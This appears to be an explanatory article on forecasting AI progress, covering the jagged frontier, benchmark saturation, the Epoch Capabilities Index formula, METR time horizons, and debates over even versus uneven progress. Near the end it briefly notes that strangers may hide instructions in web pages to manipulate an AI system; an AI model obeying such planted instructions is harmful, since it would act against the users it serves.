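# Easy and hard tasks in AI forecasting: even progress, uneven progress, sudden bursts and limits in principle

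## What the boundary between easy and hard tasks is, and why forecasts depend on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some tasks far better than people and fail at others that look no harder. Researchers call this uneven boundary the jagged frontier. Forecasters disagree about how it will move. Some expect AI to improve evenly across tasks, some expect lasting gaps, some expect AI to master seemingly hard tasks in quick succession, and some hold that certain tasks, with codebreaking as the standard example, are impossible for AI in principle.

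Playing a toy piano and putting clothes into a washing machine are both easy for an adult. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave nine language models, AI systems that learn mainly from text, control of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The best of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did very well on the piano task. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that no model got a single garment into the washing machine.

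The result is easy to explain in hindsight. Pressing a piano key doesn't require the robot to grip anything, but handling a shirt does, and the models could hardly grip at all. Whenever one of them got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers. People could not have predicted this from their own experience of the two tasks, and might well have guessed that the piano would be harder.

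### Three meanings of "hard"

A task can be hard for people, as measured by how many fail at it or how long they take. It can be hard for today's models, as measured by their success rate on a given date. Or it can be hard for any computer, meaning that no program can finish it in a feasible time. Much confusion about AI progress comes from mixing up these three meanings of "hard".

How hard a task is for people partly predicts how hard it is for models. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 long office and desktop tasks, 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours were also hard for the five models compared, meaning that their average score, with credit for partial work, was below 0.3. But of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the models (an average above 0.7), and 44.4% were hard. One task that gave the models trouble has a pop-up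 window that drifts across the screen. People close it easily, but a model chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the window has moved by the time it clicks.

Models can also do well on tasks that people find hard. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on items that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had got wrong, and the researchers could not find a single cause when they reviewed those items by hand.

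Moravec's paradox is the classic early statement that the tasks people find hard can differ from the tasks that are hard for computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult at checkers or on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking evolved over millions of years and now happen without effort or awareness, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels laborious. If that is right, the effort a person feels is a poor guide to how much computation a task takes.

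Recent evidence mostly fits this pattern. Humanity's Sixth Sense is a set of 522 questions about pictures and video clips. One sample question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) is whether two more white books would fit on a shelf. The shelf has visible gaps, but GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both answered no on all three attempts. A Russian-language report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), says people scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 53.6%. It attributes 94% of the errors to visual details that the models missed and only 5% to faulty logic. But movement no longer looks like the fixed weakness it was in 1988. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes an OpenAI employee connecting GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and having it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference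 image. By the fifth attempt, the painting was strikingly good.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems. It is saturated when the best systems score so high that testers can no longer use it to tell them apart. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so a better model could score at most two percentage points higher.

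A model can saturate a benchmark without mastering the work it samples. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked version of the original OSWorld, whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* raised the typical length to about 1.6 hours, and the same model completed 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 54.8% with credit for partial work, so the line between what a model can and cannot do also depends on the scoring rule. The line also moves over time. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a partial-credit score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra a few months later, though OpenAI measured that score itself and on a subset of a later release of the benchmark.

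The harness is the software around a model in a test, which determines its tools, its memory and how many attempts it gets. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle environments whose rules the player must discover, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's model and 62.7% with the neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A harness can also change which model scores higher. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that on a test of personal errands, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another.

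A task can go from hard to easy while the model stays the same. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which the group Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software. With new controls and the same limit on model calls, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

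Whether a model can do a task also depends on how reliably it must succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When success was required every time, across repeated runs and close variants of a prompt, the average dropped to 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong, so the scores reflect weak spots and are little guide to performance on the average easy question.

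A hurdle is a task or benchmark that people widely believe to be beyond the AI systems of its day. Mathematics was one example. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on grade-school problems, against 60% for children aged nine to twelve, and that the researchers were elated. By late 2026 OpenAI was reporting solutions to hundreds of open research problems. Because a hurdle depends on what people believe, an AI system that clears it can also show that the belief was wrong. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* gives the example of chess. People assumed that a machine would need general thinking to play it, but programs then played it by searching through moves.

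### Why a forecast needs the boundary

Every estimate of AI's economic effect includes a guess about which tasks AI will be able to perform. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. Language models could affect about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, and automating 23% of those would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Costs on these tasks fall by about 15%, which raises productivity by 17.6% (1/0.85 − 1). Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%. The 20% is the boundary between easy and hard tasks, held where it stood at the time of the estimate. If that share grew to 80% and nothing else changed, the estimated gain would be four times as large.

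Forecasters can treat the same unsolved task, such as the laundry, in very different ways. One approach is to extrapolate a general index. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, rates each system by its odds of beating a reference system called π0. The leader's rating rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the twelve months before. Playground calculates that if the recent pace holds, the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. That forecast depends heavily on which pace continues, because ninefold growth every three months compounds to more than 6,500-fold in a year, while the earlier pace gives 2.4-fold. A forecaster who applies the index to laundry must also assume that progress on laundry follows it.

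Another forecaster asks what type of task laundry is. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* lists properties that could keep AI's abilities uneven, including whether a task is physical and whether success is easy to verify. Laundry is physical, which counts against an early solution, but it is also easy to check whether a shirt is in the drum, which should help training. The forecaster therefore needs a reason to give one property more weight than the other.

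A forecaster who has seen AI overcome earlier obstacles would look at what happened on similar tasks. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks from August 2025 to August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds within three months. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 21-fold rise would take an even chance to about 95%.) On this reasoning, a forecaster can infer little about next spring from a score of zero today. The weakness of this reasoning is that it depends on which comparison the forecaster chooses. Second Thoughts observed in 2023 that self-driving cars were still not ready for general use 16 years after a promising public contest, because each problem engineers solved exposed others.

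A forecaster who starts from the limits of computation asks whether any efficient method exists for a task. One exists for laundry, because human brains do it. This removes one possible obstacle but doesn't establish when AI will be able to do laundry. For recovering a secret key from a well-designed cipher, the answer to the same question could settle the forecast.

### Erdil's two methods

In March 2025, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, divided forecasting into two methods. The first extrapolates from what AI can do now and how fast that has changed. The second estimates a task's intrinsic difficulty from the computation the human brain uses, the data available for training, and the resources needed to tell a system whether it has succeeded.

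Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but he argues that it misleads on tasks AI cannot do at all, because forecasters picture future systems as improved versions of present ones. In 2013 Frey and Osborne tied automation to whether a programmer could write down rules for every contingency, and deep learning then produced programs whose workings nobody had written down. Economists next described AI as a machine for cheap prediction, shortly before systems that write and draw arrived. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities has no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

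For tasks beyond current systems, Erdil treats the brain as proof that a solution exists and asks what it would take to match it. He lists four resources that should suffice:

- about 10¹⁵ operations a second while running
- about 10²⁴ operations of training, roughly what a brain performs by the age of 30
- as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, a bound he takes from the size of the genome, which evolution found with less than 10⁴⁵ operations of search

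He argues that developers already have the first three for most tasks and lack the algorithm. To estimate the chance of finding it by 2030, he assumes the search is equally likely to succeed at any order of magnitude between the computation spent so far, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of those fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for doubt about the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

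The 20% estimate depends heavily on the assumed ceiling, and lowering that to 10³⁶ would raise the estimate to 50%. Spreading probability evenly over fifteen orders of magnitude also reflects ignorance. The method is more convincing about the order in which AI will master different tasks. Erdil expected AI to reach human level first where it has more data than people and where evolution has not given people especially good algorithms, which put scientific reasoning ahead of perception and movement. AI's abilities in mathematics and laundry in late 2026 fit that order. Erdil also warned that drawing a straight line through poor early robot scores might make success look decades or centuries away, and the recent speed of progress in robotics fits that warning.

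### Speed and shape

Two forecasters can agree on how fast AI is improving and still disagree about what it will be able to do next year. Suppose the average success rate on a benchmark of ten tasks rises from 20% to 50% in a year. Every task might have gone from 20% to 50%, in which case a forecaster can use the average to predict next year's success rate on any task. The averages would be the same if two tasks were already at 100%, three more went from zero to 100%, and five stayed at zero, but then the average doesn't show which of those five AI will succeed at next.

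Playground's index rose 2.4-fold in a year, but results on precision tasks did not change. Progress can also be slow and then sudden. The top robot system's odds against π0 stayed flat for most of two years, then climbed to 104 times by November 2026. Something similar can happen within a single task. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, had expected that AI systems might need many more actions than a person even when they solved an environment. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead describes "a more binary-like pattern", in which a leading model generally works about as efficiently as people do once it has grasped the rules.

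The boundary between easy and hard tasks matters even if AI eventually surpasses people at most or all things. Toner allows that this may happen, but still wants forecasters to spend more time on the order in which abilities arrive and the gaps between them, because that order affects who gains power, who loses out, and how people go on to develop AI.

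## The view that progress is broadly even

Some forecasters expect AI to improve at roughly the same pace on most tasks. They argue that one general ability explains most of what a model can do, so a model that is better at mathematics is usually also better at programming and reading charts. They also argue that this ability rises along a steady trend. If both claims hold, a forecaster can estimate how much ability a task needs and use the trend to predict when models will have it.

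The main evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks.

### How the index works

A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because benchmarks saturate and newer models therefore take different tests from older ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to put them all on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

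score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's latent ability, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the researchers infer from its scores.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- α is the benchmark's slope. It is high if the questions are all about equally hard, and low if they range from easy to very hard.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

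A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores σ(0), which is 50%.

The formula does not fix a scale, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore assign a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to one benchmark, WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading. They estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)) = 1/1.202, or 83%. GPT-5's estimated ability is 2.65, which gives a predicted score of 93%.

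Suppose another benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 5. For GPT-4, α(C − D) is 5 × (1.60 − 2.5) = −4.5, which gives a score of 1%. For GPT-5 it is 0.75, which gives 68%. The same gain in ability adds 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 67 on the harder test. People who believe in even progress are therefore not troubled by sudden jumps on particular benchmarks, because steadily rising ability can still produce a jump when it passes the difficulty of a benchmark with a steep slope.

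The researchers know the scores and have to estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on extreme values. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

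For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the values so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One unit on the original scale is then about 24 points. A model with a given index value can score very differently on different benchmarks. In data published by Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini had an index value of 142 but scored 78% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath.

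The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and known errors in the questions, and uses each model's best result on a benchmark when there are several. In November 2026 it changed its statistical method. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the new method, which treats each score as a noisy reading around its expected value, with the most noise at 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. This produces a range of plausible values for each model.

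### How much one number explains

Ho and colleagues compared the actual scores with the scores the formula predicts from ability, difficulty and slope. The formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy, because the researchers fitted it to the same scores.

As a harder test, Ho and colleagues used the index to predict METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete and were not among the index's 38 benchmarks. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the index accounted for 85% of the variation. When they predicted time horizons from single benchmarks instead, the median was 62% across the 18 with enough data. Combining many benchmarks seems to capture something that most single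 benchmarks measure less well.

The errors also follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch separately analyzed nearly the same data and found that two dimensions explain most of the variation. One is close to the general index, and he called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

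The strength of the general factor also depends on which models the researchers compare. Their sample runs from small models of 2023 to the best of 2025, a range so wide that the later models will score higher on almost any test. The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so a difference in specialty can easily outweigh a difference in general ability among them. The index therefore predicts how models will change over several years much better than it predicts which of two current rivals will do a given task.

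### The trend since GPT-4

The formula contains no dates, so the trend over time could have taken any shape. When Ho and colleagues plotted the best model at each point in time, they found something close to a straight line. Frontier ability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that continues, frontier ability would reach about 4.4 by October 2028, which they translate into a time horizon of about 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

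In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 has an index value of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the best model, Claude Fable 5 of June 2026, has 162.5. Later in September, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167, close to the trend value of 165.3 for its launch week. Globaia, an organisation that charts Epoch's data, has since put the frontier at 174. It also puts GPT-4 at 122, so its figures probably come from a later version of the index, and subtracting one version's value from the other's would be misleading.

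The trend is less smooth over shorter periods. Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year after GPT-4, scored only 0.3 points higher, and no model beat Claude Fable 5 for nearly three months in the summer of 2026.

Ho and colleagues' work also suggests why ability might rise steadily. Among models that a developer trained in the same way, ability rose roughly with the logarithm of training computation, by about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase. Better algorithms contributed about 0.30 of the total yearly rise of 0.55 units. For extra computation to supply the other 0.25, developers would have to multiply it by about 4.5 each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the recent growth in spending on computing fairly close to that rate, at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. But Ho and colleagues based their estimate of computation's effect on only twelve models, all from Meta's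 LLaMA series, and the yearly saving from better algorithms could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold. On this calculation, the trend would also slow if spending stopped multiplying.

### The change of pace in 2024

Progress may have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best fit was two straight lines meeting in April 2024, with ability rising by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it. They could not be sure of the break, because the later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just under their threshold of a doubling. Their method also wrongly detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average in simulated data with no change of pace.

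Using data from December 2021 onward, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. A later analysis separates reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, from other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The frontier among reasoning models has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among other models.

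The most careful study is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The researchers took four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight curves to each, from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date. To see which curve would have given the best forecasts, they fitted each one to the early data, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

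On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. WeirdML showed no change of pace. The researchers suggest this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. They also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

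The three measures that sped up are not independent. Epoch now counts METR's time horizon as one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, which also includes three of the benchmarks in the mathematics index. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

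The change of pace weakens the claim of a steady trend more than the claim of a general ability. A forecaster who extended the line for non-reasoning models from September 2024 would have expected an index value of about 145 two years later, but GPT-6 Astra reached 167. That error is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In defence of even progress, the new trend was also straight, and anyone who noticed it by mid-2025 would have forecast 2026 well. But this means that extending a trend works between changes in how developers build models and doesn't help predict the next change.

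### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability in a unit that is easier to picture. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. The formula is the same as Epoch's, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that METR bases difficulty on how long people take. A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose length equals its horizon.

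Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour at 50% reliability, and β is 0.7 when the logarithms are in base 2. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the model's chance of success is σ(−1.4), or 20%. Its chance on a 15-minute task is 80%, so its horizon at 80% reliability is 15 minutes.

The two measures mostly rise together:

| Model | Release | ECI | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
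| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 293 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 719 minutes |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same index value, but the Claude model's horizon is more than a third longer. That fits the pattern of Claude models being especially good at programming.

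In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% reliability. Estimates of the recent pace vary, but all show faster growth than the long-run average.

METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the strongest models. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails as well as many that it completes. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, that length lies at or beyond the end of the suite, and a different result on one or two long tasks can move the estimate by hours. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements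 above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR must pay skilled people for days of work on each one. The estimates also depend on statistical choices. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. (The table shows corrected values for the two Opus models and uncorrected values for the others.) A model's horizon in software also can't stand in for its horizon in other kinds of work, which may be far shorter.

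### Christiano's argument for continuity

A trend can hold for years and then break, so people who believe in even progress also need a reason to expect the trend to continue. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reason in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before any system does something extremely well, another system will do it slightly worse. If the slightly worse version is useful, somebody will build and sell it. For example, programmers were already paying for tools that completed a line of code before any model could write a whole program.

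Competition makes sudden leaps less likely. A developer who found an easy way to make systems much better would gain a lot, so many well-funded teams are looking for such changes and will make the easiest ones first. A large leap requires all of them to have missed something valuable, which becomes less likely as more people search. Christiano expected gradual progress to show up in the economy, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

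Human evolution is a natural counterexample. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so nothing pushed them to be even moderately good at it. AI developers, however, constantly select for useful abilities.

Epoch's data fit his argument. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no new record on the index beat the last one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the recent rate. GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 4.5 points equaled about four months of progress. In late 2025 the ten best models, which came from several competing companies, were within 0.2 units of each other, or about four and a half months.

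But the argument applies best to tasks that many people are working on and where a mediocre result is still useful. A robot that gets half the laundry into the machine may help its owner, but a mathematical proof with one false step may be useless. There are exceptions even with strong competition. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were far more powerful for their weight than any earlier explosive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano in 2021, replied that people can rarely use a smooth curve to predict what a system at a given point on it will be able to do.

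### Does the index measure distance or only order?

If one model consistently scores higher than another, it is probably more capable, but it is much less clear by how much. Similarly, a student who gets six out of ten exam questions right isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. If benchmark scores only rank models, words such as "steady" and "accelerating" may mostly describe the chosen scale rather than AI.

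The size of the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the scale used. METR's horizon grew by 426 minutes, more than in the whole previous history of AI. That increase amounts to 1.3 doublings. The newer model gained 5 points on Epoch's index, about a sixth of the total rise since GPT-4.

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this comes from the choice of formula, and another formula fits the scores equally well. Let A = e^C and B = e^D. Epoch's equation then becomes

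score = A^α/(A^α + B^α)

Every predicted score stays the same. GPT-4's predicted WinoGrande score, for example, is 4.95/5.95, which is still 83%. But a yearly gain of 0.55 in C multiplies A by 1.73, so progress that is linear in C is exponential in A. Benchmark results can't show which scale is right.

This objection is correct about the word "ability", but it leaves much of the forecast intact. "Steady" can be defined without a natural unit of intelligence, to mean that the odds of success on each benchmark grow by a constant factor each year. At 0.55 units a year, the odds rise by a factor of 1.7 each year on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by a factor of about 16 on one with a slope of 5. A forecaster can check whether the odds on each benchmark follow this pattern.

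The choice of scale also doesn't affect the predicted dates, as long as the forecaster converts the whole trend. A straight line in C and the matching exponential in A predict the same scores on the same days. Forecasts can go wrong when the forecaster draws a straight line on whichever scale the chart happens to use. Past results are the only good guide to which scale produces straight lines, and Epoch's cover less than four years.

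A sharp change of pace would also appear in both C and A, because converting C to A bends a straight line gradually and can't create a sudden change in slope. If C was rising almost twice as fast just after April 2024 as just before it, then so was A. However, Epoch's data are too noisy to rule out a gradual curve, and a change in the tests themselves could create a sudden change in slope.

### Who chooses the benchmarks

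People usually write benchmarks to tell current models apart. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. The last two conditions favour subjects that the industry already cares about and tests on which models are improving. None of the 59 benchmarks involves controlling a robot in the real world, so the index would not change if robots stopped getting better at laundry.

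The choice of tests can also change the ranking. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a rival index, revised its set of tests twice in about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 before the changes and by 57 to 55 after the first one, and that the two tied at 53 after the second. The models were the same throughout. Epoch's method corrects for differences in difficulty between tests, but it can't correct for too many tests of one kind. As Ho and colleagues point out, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

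This could explain part of the acceleration in 2024. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from that year on test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models improved. As such tests made up more of the index, "general ability" may have come to mean something closer to reasoning. WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration. That fits this explanation, but it also fits Epoch's suggestion that recent training didn't suit WeirdML. Researchers could separate the two explanations by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. But strong models get nearly full marks on many old benchmarks, so researchers would have less data on the models for which they need it most.

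The bias is limited because developers can't choose the results of the tests that Epoch runs itself, and a benchmark that measured an unrelated skill would fit the formula poorly. The agreement across dozens of tests by different authors is evidence that abilities at a computer tend to improve together, but it is weaker evidence about jobs. In November 2026 Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the index.

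## The view that progress is uneven and will stay so

Some forecasters accept that AI is improving on average but expect it to remain much better at some tasks than at others that people find equally hard. They argue that this unevenness comes from how developers train AI systems and how people use them, and that general improvement won't remove those causes. If they are right, an index of overall ability poorly predicts when AI will be able to do a particular job, because the job may depend on one task at which AI improves slowly.

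### The experiment that named the jagged frontier

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026) compared how 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with and without GPT-4, then the most capable model available. They gave 385 consultants a product-development project and the other 373 a business case. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

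The first project was to invent a shoe for a neglected market. It had 18 parts, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. In the business case, consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
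|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: share of parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |

On the shoe project, GPT-4 also made people about 25% faster and improved quality by an average of 32%. (Mollick's 2023 post on the working paper, *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* in One Useful Thing, gives the often-quoted figure of 40%.) On the business case, the two groups with GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the group without it. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews, and that consultants tended to trust its analysis. The introduction to prompting seems to have lowered accuracy further, although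 the difference between the two AI groups was only weakly significant.

The consultants had little warning that their answers were wrong. Graders who did not know the right answer rated recommendations written with GPT-4 as clearer and more persuasive than those written without it, even when the GPT-4 recommendations were incorrect.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose tasks on either side of the frontier, testing drafts until GPT-4 could do the shoe project from simple prompts but needed human guidance on the business case. The experiment shows that experienced professionals can fail to notice where a model is unreliable. Because the tasks were chosen this way, it can't show how common tasks GPT-4 can't do reliably alone are, especially as it included only one. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the experiment can't show whether the unevenness will last, which depends on what causes it.

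### Why some tasks improve faster than others

One proposed cause is that developers can train models much more effectively on checkable tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A proof checker or a test suite can easily mark millions of attempts. Nobody can do the same for business strategies, whose results may take years to appear. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote a 2025 post by Andrej Karpathy, a leading AI developer, who wrote that models "spike" in ability near domains where such rewards exist. Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the everyday example of planning a child's summer. Parents have to combine camps, dates, reviews and friends' plans, which isn't intellectually demanding but is hard to score. How long this keeps progress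 uneven depends partly on whether skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to others.

Training data is also plentiful in some fields and scarce in others. Developers can generate games and programming exercises by computer, but many of the ways a travel-booking system can fail only show up when it deals with real airlines and customers. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that much of this learning must happen inside real organisations, which limits how fast AI can improve. Developers must wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system makes mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asks whether training in games and simulations could make systems so good at learning that they need little real experience. Narayanan agrees that such a result would be strong evidence against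 his view.

A third cause is the lack of lasting memory. An employee who hears on Monday that a client wants paper invoices will usually remember it on Friday. A language model does not learn permanently from its work, so a person or a program has to put the note into its input each time. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), Mollick cites research that found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics and reasoning but very little in memory. He adds that AI companies are working on the problem but may find it harder than they expect.

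Even with better memory, a model would still need to be given the right information. Programmers can often give a model all the code it needs, because code is text. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown. The colleague uses several awkward financial systems and has to know which guidance is out of date, who can approve an exception, and whether to email or phone them. Most of this isn't written down, and a system built for Georgetown might be of little use at another university.

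Errors also do more harm in some settings than in others. Narayanan finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a user can correct a bad paragraph but may be unable to undo a bad purchase. He wants researchers to measure reliability separately from capability. Cotra asked whether he would change his mind if a small team built a reliable shopping agent that was slow and expensive because it checked everything three times. He said this would be very convincing, since he expects costs to fall quickly, but he had seen no sign that extra computation alone could make agents reliable.

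Toner adds two more causes. The first is that some users have adversaries. A scientist's colleagues want the AI to work, but strangers on the web may hide instructions in a page to manipulate it, and a military opponent also has strong reason to make it misbehave. The second is that some tasks have a physical side that is easy to overlook. Robots in some materials laboratories can already mix powders and measure the result, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds that they don't quite fit, and rebuilds them. She doubts that an AI system without such hands-on experience could advise him as well as a senior colleague could over a video call.

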